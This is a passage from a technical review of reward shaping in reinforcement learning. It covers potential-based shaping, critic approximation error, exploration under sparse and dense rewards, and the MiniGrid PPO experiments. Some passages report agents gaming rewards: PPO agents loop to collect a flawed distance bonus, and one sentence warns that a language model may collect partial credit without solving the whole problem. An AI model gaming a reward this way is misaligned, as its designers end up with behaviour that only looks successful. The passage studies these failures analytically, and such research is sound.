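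The features come from a singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into components ordered by strength. The matrix here records how each action changes the agent's future visits to states and actions, compared with the policy's average action. Feature i has a strength σᵢ between 0 and 1, and ⟨gᵢ, r⟩ measures how strongly the reward r depends on it. The method keeps the k strongest features, so its squared error is

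(γ/(1 − γ))² × the sum of σᵢ²⟨gᵢ, r⟩² over the dropped features

Shaping leaves the whole advantage unchanged but moves credit between the two parts. A good potential moves credit that the dropped features would have carried into the immediate reward, where the method computes it exactly. Let b be the list of numbers σᵢ⟨gᵢ, r⟩ for the dropped features, and let z be the same list for the shaping term. The squared error after shaping is proportional to ‖b + z‖², so shaping does not raise it if and only if

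2⟨b, z⟩ + ‖z‖² ≤ 0

The shaping term has to offset the lost credit without overshooting too far. With one dropped feature and b = 1, the squared error does not increase as long as z is between −2 and 0. It is zero at z = −1, a quarter of the original at −0.5, and four times the original at −3.

The theorem also gives the squared error in a second form:

γ² × ‖(I − Πₖ) C T (V − Φ)‖²

Here V − Φ is the potential's error in predicting the values. T gives the expected error in the state each action leads to, C subtracts the policy's average over actions, and I − Πₖ removes whatever the k features can express. An error in the potential therefore does harm only if it differs between the states that the available actions lead to and the features cannot express that difference. Tang and colleagues conclude that value prediction error alone is the wrong test of a potential.

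The two tests can give very different results in the corridor. Take the coin-flipping policy and keep no features, so that the learner compares only immediate shaped rewards. Suppose Φ equals the policy's value function except that it is 100 too high at distances 1 and 3. From distance 2, both steps lead to a cell with the same error, so the error cancels and the correct step still looks better. Now suppose Φ is wrong only at distance 3, where it is 0.4 too high. This adds 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 in favour of stepping away from distance 2, which is more than the true difference of 0.34 between the two actions, so the much smaller value error makes the learner choose the wrong step.

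This also explains the pattern in the zigzag example. At distances 2 and 3, both neighbouring cells have the same potential, and the correct step keeps the higher TD error. The preference reverses only at the two ends, where one option is the goal or the wall.

Tang and colleagues also give a formula for the best weighted mix of any set of candidate potentials. If the candidates are unrestricted, Φ = V brings the error to zero, but the designer has to evaluate the policy first to get V.

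### A test with a taxi

Tang and colleagues tried the idea on Taxi, a small simulated task in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. The delivery reward is non-zero for only 4 of the 2,400 combinations of state and action. The first 64 of the 399 features account for 0.88 per cent of the total of σᵢ²⟨gᵢ, r⟩², while those after the 256th account for 66.0 per cent. A compressed representation therefore loses nearly all the information about how to earn this reward.

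The result of a single policy update was scored on a scale where 0 is the reference policy and 1 is the optimal one. With exact features and the original reward, the score stayed near zero up to 280 features and reached 1 only with all 399. Shaping the reward with potentials that leave delayed credit only in the first 4, 16 or 64 features made that many exact features enough to recover the optimal policy. With features learned from data, the scores were 0.47, 0.41 and 0.40, against about zero without shaping. When the potentials were also built from the learned features, the scores fell to 0.25, 0.17 and 0.11.

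The optimal policy is the same with and without shaping, so the experiment isolates the effect of how well the reward fits the learner. But computing the potential requires most of the evaluation that a critic is meant to do. The potential is the reference policy's value function for the part of the reward that the chosen features leave out. Since the first 64 features account for less than 1 per cent of the total reward, the potential has to cover more than 99 per cent.

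The first potentials also relied on exact knowledge of how the taxi moves. Potentials estimated from a million recorded transitions did equally well, but those estimated from 30,000 gave no improvement, even though that is an average of more than ten transitions per state-action pair.

### Smooth rewards and values that jump

Many critics fit smooth functions more easily than jagged ones. In *The Laplacian Keyboard*, Chandrasekar and Machado (2026) measure how the smoothness of a reward affects the error in its values. They treat states as nodes in a graph, linked by a given policy's transitions, and compute the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, which are patterns over the states. The first eigenvector is constant, and later ones vary more and more sharply between neighbouring states. A basis truncated to the first k eigenvectors can therefore reproduce smooth rewards well but jagged ones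 badly.

Their measure of roughness is the graph total variation:

‖r‖_G = √(½ × sum over pairs of states of P(i, j)(r(i) − r(j))²)

where P(i, j) is the probability of moving from i to j. Consider four cells in a row, with a probability of ½ of moving between neighbours. The rewards 0, 0, 1, 1 have a roughness of 0.71, and the rewards 0, 1, 0, 1 have a roughness of 1.22. Chandrasekar and Machado prove that replacing a reward with its approximation changes the optimal value of any state by at most

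‖r‖_G / ((1 − γ)√λₖ₊₁)

where λₖ₊₁ is the eigenvalue of the first pattern left out, a measure of how sharply that pattern varies. The bound is tighter for smoother rewards and larger bases.

An experiment tested the bound in Four-Rooms, a grid of 104 cells divided into rooms with narrow doorways. It approximated four rewards of increasing complexity with bases of different sizes and computed the optimal values of each approximation. The true error never exceeded the bound, and smooth rewards gave "substantially lower approximation error" than noisier ones.

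This supports the idea that some rewards suit a limited representation better than others, but it is weak evidence about equivalent rewards. The four rewards define different tasks, so the optimal policy changes along with the smoothness. The basis is also used to approximate the reward, from which an exact planner computes the values, whereas a critic has to fit the values themselves. Rewards and values can differ a lot in smoothness. In the corridor, the goal reward is concentrated on a single cell, yet a straight line fits its optimal values to within 0.005.

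Values can also change abruptly when a robot handles objects. In *One for All*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They built a transformer in which each layer carries out one TD update. It estimates a state's value from its similarity to the states in a recorded trajectory, which works well if the value function is smooth on the scale set by the similarity measure.

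Under MetaWorld's standard rewards, He and colleagues found the value function "highly discontinuous". They followed a trained model through an episode of Pick-Place, in which the arm must pick up an object and move it to a target position. The TD error was near zero at first but later rose to about 10, while the values were about 100. They therefore reported their main results only for the early part of each episode.

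Multiplying all rewards by a constant would not change the relative error in He and colleagues' construction, although they suggest that rescaling could help. The estimates start at zero and every update is proportional to the rewards, so with the same weights the error and the values scale by the same factor. Subtracting a potential could help more. If the value jumps by 50 when the gripper closes on the object, subtracting a potential that jumps by 50 at the same moment leaves a continuous remainder for the critic to fit. He and colleagues did not test this or compare any equivalent rewards. Their experiments evaluate fixed policies, so they also do not show whether the error would lead a learner to worse actions.

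In these experiments, the fit depended on the critic. A version with a linear similarity measure failed on these tasks because it can represent only linear value functions. One width for the similarity measure worked on four of the five tasks. The fifth, pressing a button, needed a much narrower width, and models tuned on the other tasks diverged on it.

### Simple environments with complicated values

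Earlier theoretical work by Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the values can be far more complicated than the environment and the reward. In their example, the state is a single number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The first doubles the number and keeps only the fractional part, which shifts its binary digits one place to the left. The second does the same and adds 2⁻ᴴ, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the learner has to look. The reward is 1 if the first binary digit is 1 and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for the second action.

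Every digit eventually moves to the front, so the best policy makes as many digits as possible 1. The second action in effect flips the digit that will reach the front H steps later, so the best policy uses it exactly when digit H + 1 is 0. As the state increases from 0 to 1, that digit alternates between 0 and 1, which gives the policy 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces. With γ = 0.9, H is 10 and there are 2,048 pieces. The optimal value function is a fractal, with detail at every scale.

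Dong and colleagues also prove that even an approximate Q-function, if it is piecewise linear and its preferred actions earn at least 92 per cent of the optimal return, needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. The result also applies to shaped rewards, because shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With Φ = V*, the state values become zero and any critic for V can fit them. But a method that chooses actions from Q still has to learn where the best action switches, and no potential removes those switches.

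Zhu and colleagues construct a task in which the optimal values are complicated but the best actions are simple. The state is a string of n binary digits, each action flips two of them, and the only reward is for the string of all zeros. Flipping two digits never changes whether the number of ones is odd or even, so the learner can reach the reward only from strings with an even number of ones. The optimal value is therefore positive exactly when that number is even. A circuit of fixed depth needs exponentially many logic gates to compute this parity, but small circuits of fixed depth can compute the reward and the transitions.

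The best policy, however, is to flip two ones at every step until none remain. A potential that ignores parity and decreases as the number of ones grows is badly wrong about odd strings, since it assigns a high value to states that cannot reach the reward. But it still makes flipping two ones the best immediate move wherever the choice matters. All available moves preserve parity, so ignoring parity does not affect how the potential ranks them. This fits Tang and colleagues' point that value error is a poor test of a potential.

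Zhu and colleagues extended the separation to a wider family of environments and tested five standard simulated robotics tasks. They fitted small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to the rewards, the transitions and the optimal Q-function, which they approximated with Q-values learned by a strong standard algorithm. In all five tasks, the relative error was much larger for the Q-function than for the rewards or transitions. A simple reward formula therefore does not guarantee values that are easy to fit. But the experiment compared a Q-function with the reward that produced it, not the Q-functions of two equivalent rewards.

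These constructions may not be typical of practical tasks. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with simple transitions and a horizon of 10, and 8.6 per cent of them had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. When they used a generator designed to produce more fluctuation, 68.7 per cent had more than 1,000 pieces. But they found no realistic environment whose optimal Q-function a sufficiently large network couldn't fit. In the several they tried, including a MetaWorld task of reaching for, pushing and placing objects, ordinary networks matched the best known performance after enough training. This is compatible with the jumps that He and colleagues found, because a large trained network can fit sharp changes that a fixed similarity measure blurs.

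### Whether training finds the fit

A low approximation error means only that the architecture allows a good critic. Training can still fall well short of it, as Chandrasekar and Machado's experiments with simulated robots show. A larger basis can represent every reward that a smaller one can, and others. But for a four-legged robot, the best results without further training came from a basis with a single pattern, which tracked the height of the torso. Chandrasekar and Machado explain that extra patterns made both the representation and the policies built on it harder to learn. Better performance was possible, since an agent trained from scratch on each task scored substantially higher.

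Tang and colleagues found a similar effect in Taxi. Using all 399 features gave the optimal policy when the features were exact. Using all 399 learned features gave almost no improvement, even with their shaping method, while the potential that kept only four gave 0.25. They attribute the gain to removing unreliable learned features. The weaker features added more error than information, so the shaped reward helped partly by making them unnecessary.

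The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. In one of Dong and colleagues' random environments, the optimal Q-function has about 40,000 pieces and the optimal policy has 765. A Q-learning network with 16,384 hidden units did not find a near-optimal policy in a million episodes, which Dong and colleagues see as a sign of limited capacity. Such a network can represent at most 16,385 pieces, so it can't match the optimal Q-function exactly. But it has ample capacity for some other function that favours the same actions, because the best action switches only 764 times. Q-learning instead trains the network to match the optimal values, including detail that doesn't affect the choice of action.

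## Mathematical results on sparse and dense rewards

A table with one entry for each state-action pair can represent any Q-function exactly, so a learner that uses such a table has no critic approximation error. The learner still has to find the reward before it can fill in the table. The time this takes can depend greatly on where the designer places the reward, even among reward functions with the same optimal policies.

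### Goal rewards and step penalties

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied how many steps Q-learning needs to first reach a goal in an unknown environment. Earlier work had concluded that this number can grow exponentially with the number of states. Koenig and Simmons proved that a small change to the reward or to the initial Q-values makes the growth polynomial, and extended the analysis in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996). Their learner always takes the action with the highest Q-value, then replaces that value with r + γ max Q(s′, a′). They assume that each action has a fixed outcome and that the learner can reach the goal from every state.

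Suppose all entries start at zero and only the step into the goal earns a reward. Until the learner first reaches the goal, every update gives 0 + γ × 0 = 0. All actions stay tied, so the learner chooses among them at random and its path is a random walk.

*Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) describes a chain of n states in which one action moves the learner forward and the other returns it to the start. A random walk needs on average 3 × 2ⁿ⁻² − 2 steps to reach the end. With the goal 100 steps away, that is about 1.9 × 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10,100 in a corridor of the same length. The time can grow exponentially even when a mistake moves the learner back only one step. If each state has two actions that move one step back and one that moves one step forward, the average is 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 3n − 1.

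If the learner instead receives −1 for every step, an action's entry drops to −1 or lower the first time the learner tries it. Untried actions keep their higher value of 0, so the learner works through them instead of wandering.

A short calculation for the reset chain, with γ = 1, shows how much this helps. If U(s) is the highest entry in state s, a step from s to s′ changes one entry from U(s) to −1 + U(s′). The sum of all entries minus U of the learner's current state therefore falls by 1 on every step. This difference starts at zero, and U is zero at the goal, so when the learner reaches the goal, the entries add up to minus the number of steps it has taken. But no entry can fall below its true value, which is minus the length of the shortest route to the goal that begins with that action. In the chain of 101 states, the true values add up to −15,049, so the learner reaches the goal within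 15,049 steps however it breaks ties.

Koenig and Simmons prove that the number of steps grows no faster than n³ in any environment of this kind where no two actions in a state do the same thing. *Exploration with and without a Map* presents an environment where any algorithm that starts without knowing what its actions do can need at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, so no such algorithm can improve on the n³ order in the worst case. In another of their environments, Q-learning can need on the order of n³ steps, but a version that remembers a map and uses it to plan its way to the next untried action needs only on the order of n².

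As in the corridor, the two rewards have the same optimal policies in these tasks. The penalty's advantage also depends on the initial Q-values. Koenig obtains the same n³ bound with the goal reward if all Q-values start at 1, or at 1/γ. The result for 1/γ follows from the identity between the two rewards and Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial values. With γ = 0.9, a learner that starts at zero under the step penalty behaves exactly like one that starts at 10/9 under the goal reward. A learner that starts at −10 under the step penalty gets −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10 from every update, so it moves at random again. The speed comes from starting values that are too high for the reward, so that experience lowers them.

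These bounds cover the time to first reach the goal, not the time to learn the best route. They also assume that actions have fixed outcomes. If outcomes are random, bad luck can push an entry below its true value, and a learner that always takes the highest entry may then never try that action again. Koenig leaves the analysis of that case to future work. He also notes that grids and sliding-tile puzzles are easy even for inefficient methods, because every move can be undone. He knew of no real task resembling the reset chain. Step penalties may therefore help much less in tests on grids than in the worst case.

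### How far ahead the learner has to look

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, measure difficulty by how far ahead a learner must look to identify the right action from the rewards. They consider the states that the optimal policy can visit, which they call the critical region. A task has a reward horizon of H if, from any of those states, the best plan for the next H steps also begins with the best action for the whole task, up to a small chance of error. The best plan's return must also exceed those of other plans by enough, relative to the noise in the returns, for sampling to detect the difference.

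The algorithm repeatedly samples every H-step plan from a state, fixes the first action of the best plan, and moves on. Its learning time grows exponentially with H and less than quadratically with the size of the critical region, but does not depend on the number of states in the whole environment. With two actions and no randomness, there are 2ᴴ plans to compare, which is about a million for a horizon of 20 and 2 for a horizon of 1.

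The goal reward in the five-cell corridor has a horizon of 4, because no shorter plan from the far cell receives any reward. Shaping with V* reduces the horizon to 1. Under the step penalty the horizon is 5, because every four-step plan from the far cell receives the same total penalty, and a plan that reaches the goal avoids further penalty only from the fifth step. By this measure, the step penalty is slightly harder than the goal reward, although it was far easier for Koenig and Simmons's learner. Laud and DeJong's algorithm samples all plans evenly and has no optimistic starting values, so the penalty does not lead it to favor untried actions.

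The theorem applies to whatever reward the learner receives. Shaping can shorten the horizon and also change the optimal policy, so a designer who wants to preserve that policy needs a separate guarantee, such as the one for potential-based shaping.

Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, kept the optimal policy fixed and looked for the potential that requires the least planning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, and the usual methods solve a full reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward. Replacing each candidate with an equivalent reward that needs less lookahead could make this cheaper. As their measure of planning depth they used the effective horizon, which Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan proposed in 2023:

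minimum over k of (k + log m)

Here k is a setting of a simple planning algorithm, m is the number of samples the algorithm then needs to find an optimal policy at least half the time, and the base of the logarithm is the number of actions. From an upper bound on this quantity, Cooke and colleagues derive the potential

Φ(s) = ½ (max Q_rand(s, a) + V*(s))

where Q_rand gives the values of a policy that acts at random and the maximum is over actions. In the corridor, Φ is 1, 0.77, 0.62 and 0.52 at distances 1 to 4. With the goal's potential at zero, the action with the highest immediate reward is then correct in every cell.

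The derivation is only a heuristic. It minimises the product (Q_rand − Φ)(V* − Φ), which appears inside a logarithm in the original bound. At the chosen potential, this product is zero or negative everywhere, so the logarithm is undefined.

Cooke and colleagues trained DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, on a 5 × 5 grid under three rewards with the same optimal policy, and averaged the results over 500 runs of 50,000 steps each. DQN learned faster with the shaped reward than with the original. With the third reward, produced by a standard inverse reinforcement learning method, it got stuck in one state and did not reach the goal. The three rewards also give the network different values to fit, so these differences could come from planning depth, ease of approximation, or both. Computing Φ requires V*, so they present the method as a proof of concept that does not yet reduce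 the computation needed for inverse reinforcement learning.

### Ruling out states without changing the reward

A designer with a rough idea of the optimal values can also use it to direct exploration and leave the reward alone. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, analyse this option. They start from UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus for rarely tried actions to the reward when it plans. The designer supplies an estimate Ṽ of the optimal values and a factor β such that

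V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state

The modified algorithm makes the bonus roughly proportional to Ṽ and divides it by the square root of the number of times the learner has tried the action. It also caps the estimated value of each state at βṼ(s).

Suppose one corridor leads to a return of 0.7, and another leads to a region where Ṽ is 0.3. If β is 2, the cap for that region is 0.6. The algorithm's estimates are optimistic, so its estimate for the first corridor stays at 0.7 or above, and it never needs to explore the second. If β is 3, the cap is 0.9, and the algorithm may have to explore the second corridor. A less accurate Ṽ therefore rules out fewer states.

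The main theorem bounds regret, the total return that the learner loses during training relative to the optimal policy. In its informal version, the bound after T episodes has one term that grows with log T and another that equals ordinary UCBVI's bound for only the states that Ṽ could not rule out. The second term grows with √T, so ruling out states matters more the longer training runs. In an example maze, the learner starts in the middle with the goal on one side, and a good estimate removes the other half from the search.

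Shaping affects only the exploration bonus and the caps, so the optimal policy stays fixed, and the theorem doesn't apply to a designer who adds a bonus to the reward and trains with PPO. The algorithm also receives the reward function at the start and has to learn only what its actions do. Gupta and colleagues say that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly handcraft rewards that may change the optimal policy. Their theorem doesn't cover those rewards either.

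### Rare success and late reward

A goal reward is sparse in two ways, since few courses of action earn it and it arrives only after many steps. *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) presents a model in which each kind of sparsity can vary separately.

An agent has a fixed time to reach a target in a space of D dimensions. It divides the time into M steps and chooses a velocity for each, and its endpoint is the sum of the resulting movements. The return has two parts. One is a small penalty for effort, which grows with the square of each velocity. The other is a prize for ending near the target:

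g (κ/2π)^(D/2) × exp(−κ × distance² / 2)

The number κ sets the spatial sparsity. To earn much, the agent has to finish within about 1/√κ of the target, a distance we can call the target's width. Temporal sparsity arises because the prize depends only on the endpoint, so the agent has to work out what each of its M velocities contributed. The policy adds random noise to a learned average velocity at each step, and the agent learns with REINFORCE.

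Vastola and Rajan solve for the average course of learning. Let E be the squared distance between the average endpoint and the target, in squared target widths. If the effort penalty is negligible,

rate of change of E = −c × E × exp(−E/2)

where c is a constant. Near the target the last factor is close to 1, so the error shrinks by the same proportion in each unit of time. That is exponentially fast convergence. Far away, the last factor almost stops learning. It is 0.61 at one width, 0.011 at three, and about 0.000000015 at six. The agent's random endpoints hardly ever come near the prize, so it has almost no information about which direction is better.

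Solving the equation gives the time the agent needs to come within a tenth of a width. One unit of time in this table is how long the squared error takes to fall by 63 per cent near the target. The fixed exploration noise is small compared with the target.

| Starting distance, in target widths | Time with fixed exploration | Time with adjusted exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.7 | 13 |
| 4 | 445 | 74 |
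| 6 | 3.9 million | 241 |

In the last column, the agent explores more widely along the line to the target while it is far away and narrows its exploration as it approaches, so the time grows with the cube of the distance instead of exponentially. This schedule requires knowing where the target is, but Vastola and Rajan found that something similar can happen by itself. If the target moves between episodes and the agent observes features that predict its position, learning first pushes the weights on those features away from their correct values. This spreads out the endpoints and produces more hits, which makes the task easier to learn than one with a fixed target.

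Learning slows exponentially as dimensions are added, because a typical starting point is farther from the target in squared distance, but not as time steps are added. In simulations with one and two dimensions, the learning time hardly changed with the number of time steps, M. Temporal sparsity slows learning later, when the agent can reach the target but still takes an uneven path. The endpoint error shrinks at a rate proportional to a + p, where a reflects the effort penalty and p the prize, while the unevenness shrinks at a rate proportional to a. Neither rate depends on M. If a is 0.01 and p is 1, the unevenness shrinks 101 times more slowly than the endpoint error.

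This result usefully corrects the view that delay is the main obstacle, but the model's assumptions make delay less harmful. Its movements add up, so a later step can correct an earlier error. Vastola and Rajan also scale the initial policy and the noise so that the spread of endpoints does not depend on M, so a longer episode is no less likely to hit the target. In the reset chain, by contrast, a single wrong step cancels all progress. Each additional state halves the chance that a random run from the start reaches the end, so length is harmful there because it makes success rarer. The two results agree if the main problem is the small share of behaviour that earns a reward.

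The model also leaves out sampling noise, one of the usual problems with delayed reward, because it follows average updates. A baseline critic mainly serves to reduce that noise, and Vastola and Rajan note that a critic would have no effect in their equations. Their agent also chooses all its velocities without reacting to what happens along the way, and each step has its own parameters. They do not claim that the result holds in every environment.

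### The cost of a laxer reward

Reducing κ widens the target and, without an effort penalty, leaves the best endpoint unchanged. Suppose a one-dimensional target becomes three times as wide while g stays the same. An agent that starts six original widths away then reaches the same accuracy in about 320 units of time instead of 3.9 million. But the prize is flatter near its peak, so learning there is 27 times slower. An agent that starts only one original width away needs about 126 units with the wide target and 5 with the narrow one.

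Patel, Lee and colleagues found a related trade-off in *The RL Perceptron* (2023). Their learner makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and receives a reward if enough of them match those of a hidden teacher. Requiring fewer correct decisions sped up early learning but lowered final accuracy.

An example shows why. A learner makes ten decisions and gets each one right with the same probability. A single decision affects the reward only if the other nine don't already determine it. Those nine must all be right if the reward requires ten correct decisions, and exactly six of them must be right if it requires at least seven.

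| Accuracy on each decision | Chance that one decision matters, ten required | Chance that one decision matters, seven required |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 16% |
| 95% | 63% | 0.8% |

At 50 per cent accuracy, the laxer reward gives about 84 times as many informative episodes. At 95 per cent, the learner almost always earns the laxer reward whether or not a given decision is right, so that reward can do little to correct the remaining mistakes. The stricter reward becomes more informative at about 81 per cent accuracy.

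If errors are independent and equally likely on every decision, higher accuracy raises the chance of either reward, so the two rewards rank learners in the same order. This no longer holds if a learner can choose where to make its mistakes, because a policy that always gets the same three decisions wrong earns as much under the laxer rule as a perfect one. Partial credit for a language model's answers carries the same risk, since a model may learn to collect the credit without solving the whole problem.

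## Controlled experiments that change the shaping and keep the goal

An experimenter can measure learnability by fixing the environment, the learning algorithm and the intended behaviour, and varying only the reward. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman did this in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022), using a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, where each move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise slips sideways. They chose a target policy, generated about 10 million random reward functions, and kept the 5,000 that made that policy optimal. They then trained Q-learning on each for 10,000 steps and counted the steps on which the learner's preferred action matched the target policy. The counts differed greatly, even though every reward made the same policy optimal.

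### Action gap and subjective discount

Sowerby and colleagues recommend rewards with a large action gap and a low subjective discount. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. With a large gap, small errors in the learner's estimates do not change its choice. The subjective discount is the smallest number γ̃ such that the target policy is optimal at every discount factor from γ̃ up to the environment's own γ. If the subjective discount is low, even a short-sighted learner would choose the right actions. In the random sample, Q-learning was usually faster on rewards with a low subjective discount.

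They then used linear programming to find rewards between −1 and 1 with the largest action gap for a chosen subjective discount. On the lava grid, the agent took 88,364 correct actions in 100,000 steps with one such reward, compared with 83,666 with the grid's usual reward. Learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount rather than the lowest.

Further tests on a chain of 60 states, with γ = 0.95, support three principles of design:

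- Penalise each step instead of rewarding only the goal.
- If subgoals earn rewards, make the rewards rise towards the goal. With 19 subgoals all worth −0.7 and other steps worth −1, Q-learning was slower than with no subgoal rewards at all. With a rising profile it was much faster.
- Use a dense reward only if it is carefully designed. Of two rewards with a separate value for every state, the one with an action gap near zero did much worse.

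The action gap is a doubtful explanation for the first principle. In the chain, the smallest gap is 0.0024 under the goal reward, 0.0485 under the step penalty, and 0.0509 under a combination of the two. The gaps differ because, apart from shaping, the step penalty is equivalent to 20 times the goal reward and the combination to 21 times. Multiplying the goal reward by 20 would widen its gap just as much without helping the learner find the goal. The subjective discount also depends on scale here, because Sowerby and colleagues require a gap of at least 0.01. Without that threshold, walking to the goal is optimal under all three rewards at any positive discount factor. The step penalty helps because it makes untried actions look better than tried ones, as Koenig and Simmons showed.

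Q-tables have no approximation error, so all these differences come from exploration and from how quickly information about the reward spreads through the table.

Finding such a reward by linear programming requires detailed knowledge of the environment. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simpler method, in which the designer sorts states into tiers and gives each tier a per-step reward lower than the discounted total for staying forever in the tier above. With γ = 0.9, the rewards could be 0, −1, −11 and −111. Q-learning and PPO both learned faster with tiered rewards than with a step penalty. But a tiered reward can rank policies differently from a step penalty, so this experiment does not compare equivalent rewards.

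Another of their tests changed the shaping but not the goal, by keeping the step penalty and using the tier rewards as a potential. In a grid where the agent must collect four flags in order, Q-learning starting from all-zero values took orders of magnitude longer than with the step penalty alone. Because the potential is negative, a step within a tier earns a bonus of −(1 − γ)Φ. In a tier with a potential of −111, the bonus is 11.1, far more than the step penalty of 1. Actions the learner has already tried therefore look better than untried ones, and systematic exploration stops.

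### A pre-registered test with a limited view

Khabibullaev and Dandekar extended the comparison to neural networks. They trained PPO agents on two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and preregistered their conditions, measures and statistical tests. In both tasks the agent starts in one corner of a 9 × 9 grid and must reach the opposite corner through a single opening in a barrier. The barrier is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where touching it ends the episode. The layout changes every episode. The agent has no memory, and its policy and critic see only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 window of cells.

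The original reward is sparse. The agent gets nothing until it reaches the goal, then between 0.1 and 1 depending on how quickly it got there. One potential added to this reward is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other is minus the length of the shortest walkable path. Both are scaled to equal −1 at the start. Each combination of reward, task and view had ten runs of 3 million steps, for 160 runs in all. The main measure was the area under the success curve, which is 1 for an agent that always succeeds from the start of training and 0 for one that never succeeds. The table gives the average area, with the number of runs out of ten that never learned in brackets.

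| Task and view | Sparse reward | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) |
| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential raised the area by 0.27 to 0.39 compared with both the sparse reward and the straight-line potential. Its advantage over the sparse reward was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons) but clear with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential gave no clear gain on LavaCrossing and reduced the area by 0.12 on SimpleCrossing with the small view (p = 0.002).

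The gain on LavaCrossing looks like an exploration effect. Under the sparse reward, agents soon learned to avoid the lava, and most later failures were timeouts. In 88 per cent of these, the agent had never crossed the barrier. The shortest-path potential leads the agent through the opening, while the straight-line potential can lead it up to the lava where there is no opening. With the larger view, the agent ran out of time before crossing in 23 per cent of all final test episodes under the straight-line potential, compared with 6 per cent under the shortest-path potential. On SimpleCrossing, agents easily found the opening without help, so shaping could add little.

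### Why more agents died early in training

Shaping increased deaths in the first 500,000 steps. With the larger view, 22.5 per cent of training episodes ended in lava under the sparse reward, 28.9 per cent under the shortest-path potential and 53.3 per cent under the straight-line one. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7, 43.0 and 58.2 per cent.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase, based on the rule that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5, so stepping into lava immediately earns a bonus of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns only about 0.12. An agent that continues to the goal collects the same discounted total in bonuses, plus the reward for arriving, so dying is never the better choice. But the bonus for dying comes immediately, and an untrained agent seldom reaches the goal.

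The deaths also depend on what the critic has learned. If it had already learned V − Φ, its predictions would account for the bonus of 0.5, and the TD error for stepping into lava would be −V(s), as it is without shaping. A new critic predicts values near zero, so the bonus produces a positive TD error, as do steps along the shortest path. The faster exploration and the extra deaths therefore have the same cause, because PPO reacts to the potential only to the extent that its critic has not yet learned to subtract it. The equivalence between a critic that has learned V − Φ and training without shaping is only approximate in these experiments, because the software normalised the rewards.

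The straight-line potential probably caused so many more deaths because it brings more agents to the edge of the lava. The terminal rule does not explain the difference, since both potentials reward stepping into lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 in cells next to the lava, but performance hardly changed and 56.3 per cent of early episodes still ended in death. This change penalises moving next to the lava, but it raises the bonus for then stepping into it by the same amount.

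### The bonus that broke learning

Another 20 runs used a bonus that was not potential-based. It rewarded the agent for every reduction in straight-line distance and did not penalize moving away. None of the 20 agents learned either task.

Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and earns up to 0.118 each time. Repeated forever, this loop has a discounted value of about 2, which is comparable to the return for reaching the goal. The trained agents did loop in almost every episode. They also died less often than any others on LavaCrossing, in 7.7 per cent of early episodes, presumably because they looped instead of crossing. The failure is one of correctness, because the bonus can change which behaviour is best. PPO could learn quite well from the reward, but the reward favoured looping.

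### The runs that looped and never learned

The three failures with the shortest-path potential on SimpleCrossing are harder to explain, because the potential is correct, the other seven runs reached success rates of 94 to 100 per cent, and all ten runs under the sparse reward learned the task. The three failed agents moved in loops until time ran out.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected a side effect of negative potentials. The shaping term can be split into two parts:

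γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracket measures progress. The remaining part is positive whenever Φ is negative, so the agent earns a little on every step, even if it turns on the spot or bumps into a wall. An agent that stays at the starting distance earns 0.01 per step from this part, or 3.24 over an episode of 324 steps, compared with about 0.1 in total for a successful episode of 20 steps. Discounting cancels this advantage in the full return, but the raw sum of rewards was higher in episodes where the failed agents timed out (2.51 to 2.77) than in episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

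To test this explanation, they raised the potential by 1 everywhere except in final states, so that standing still brought a small penalty instead of a bonus. Two of ten new runs still never learned, and looping was about as common as before, so the per-step bonus cannot be the whole explanation. The shift also added a penalty for reaching the goal. On these maps the shortest route is 12 steps, so the shaping term for the last step into the goal is −(1 − 1/12), or −0.92. This nearly cancels the task reward of 0.94 that an agent earns for arriving after 20 steps.

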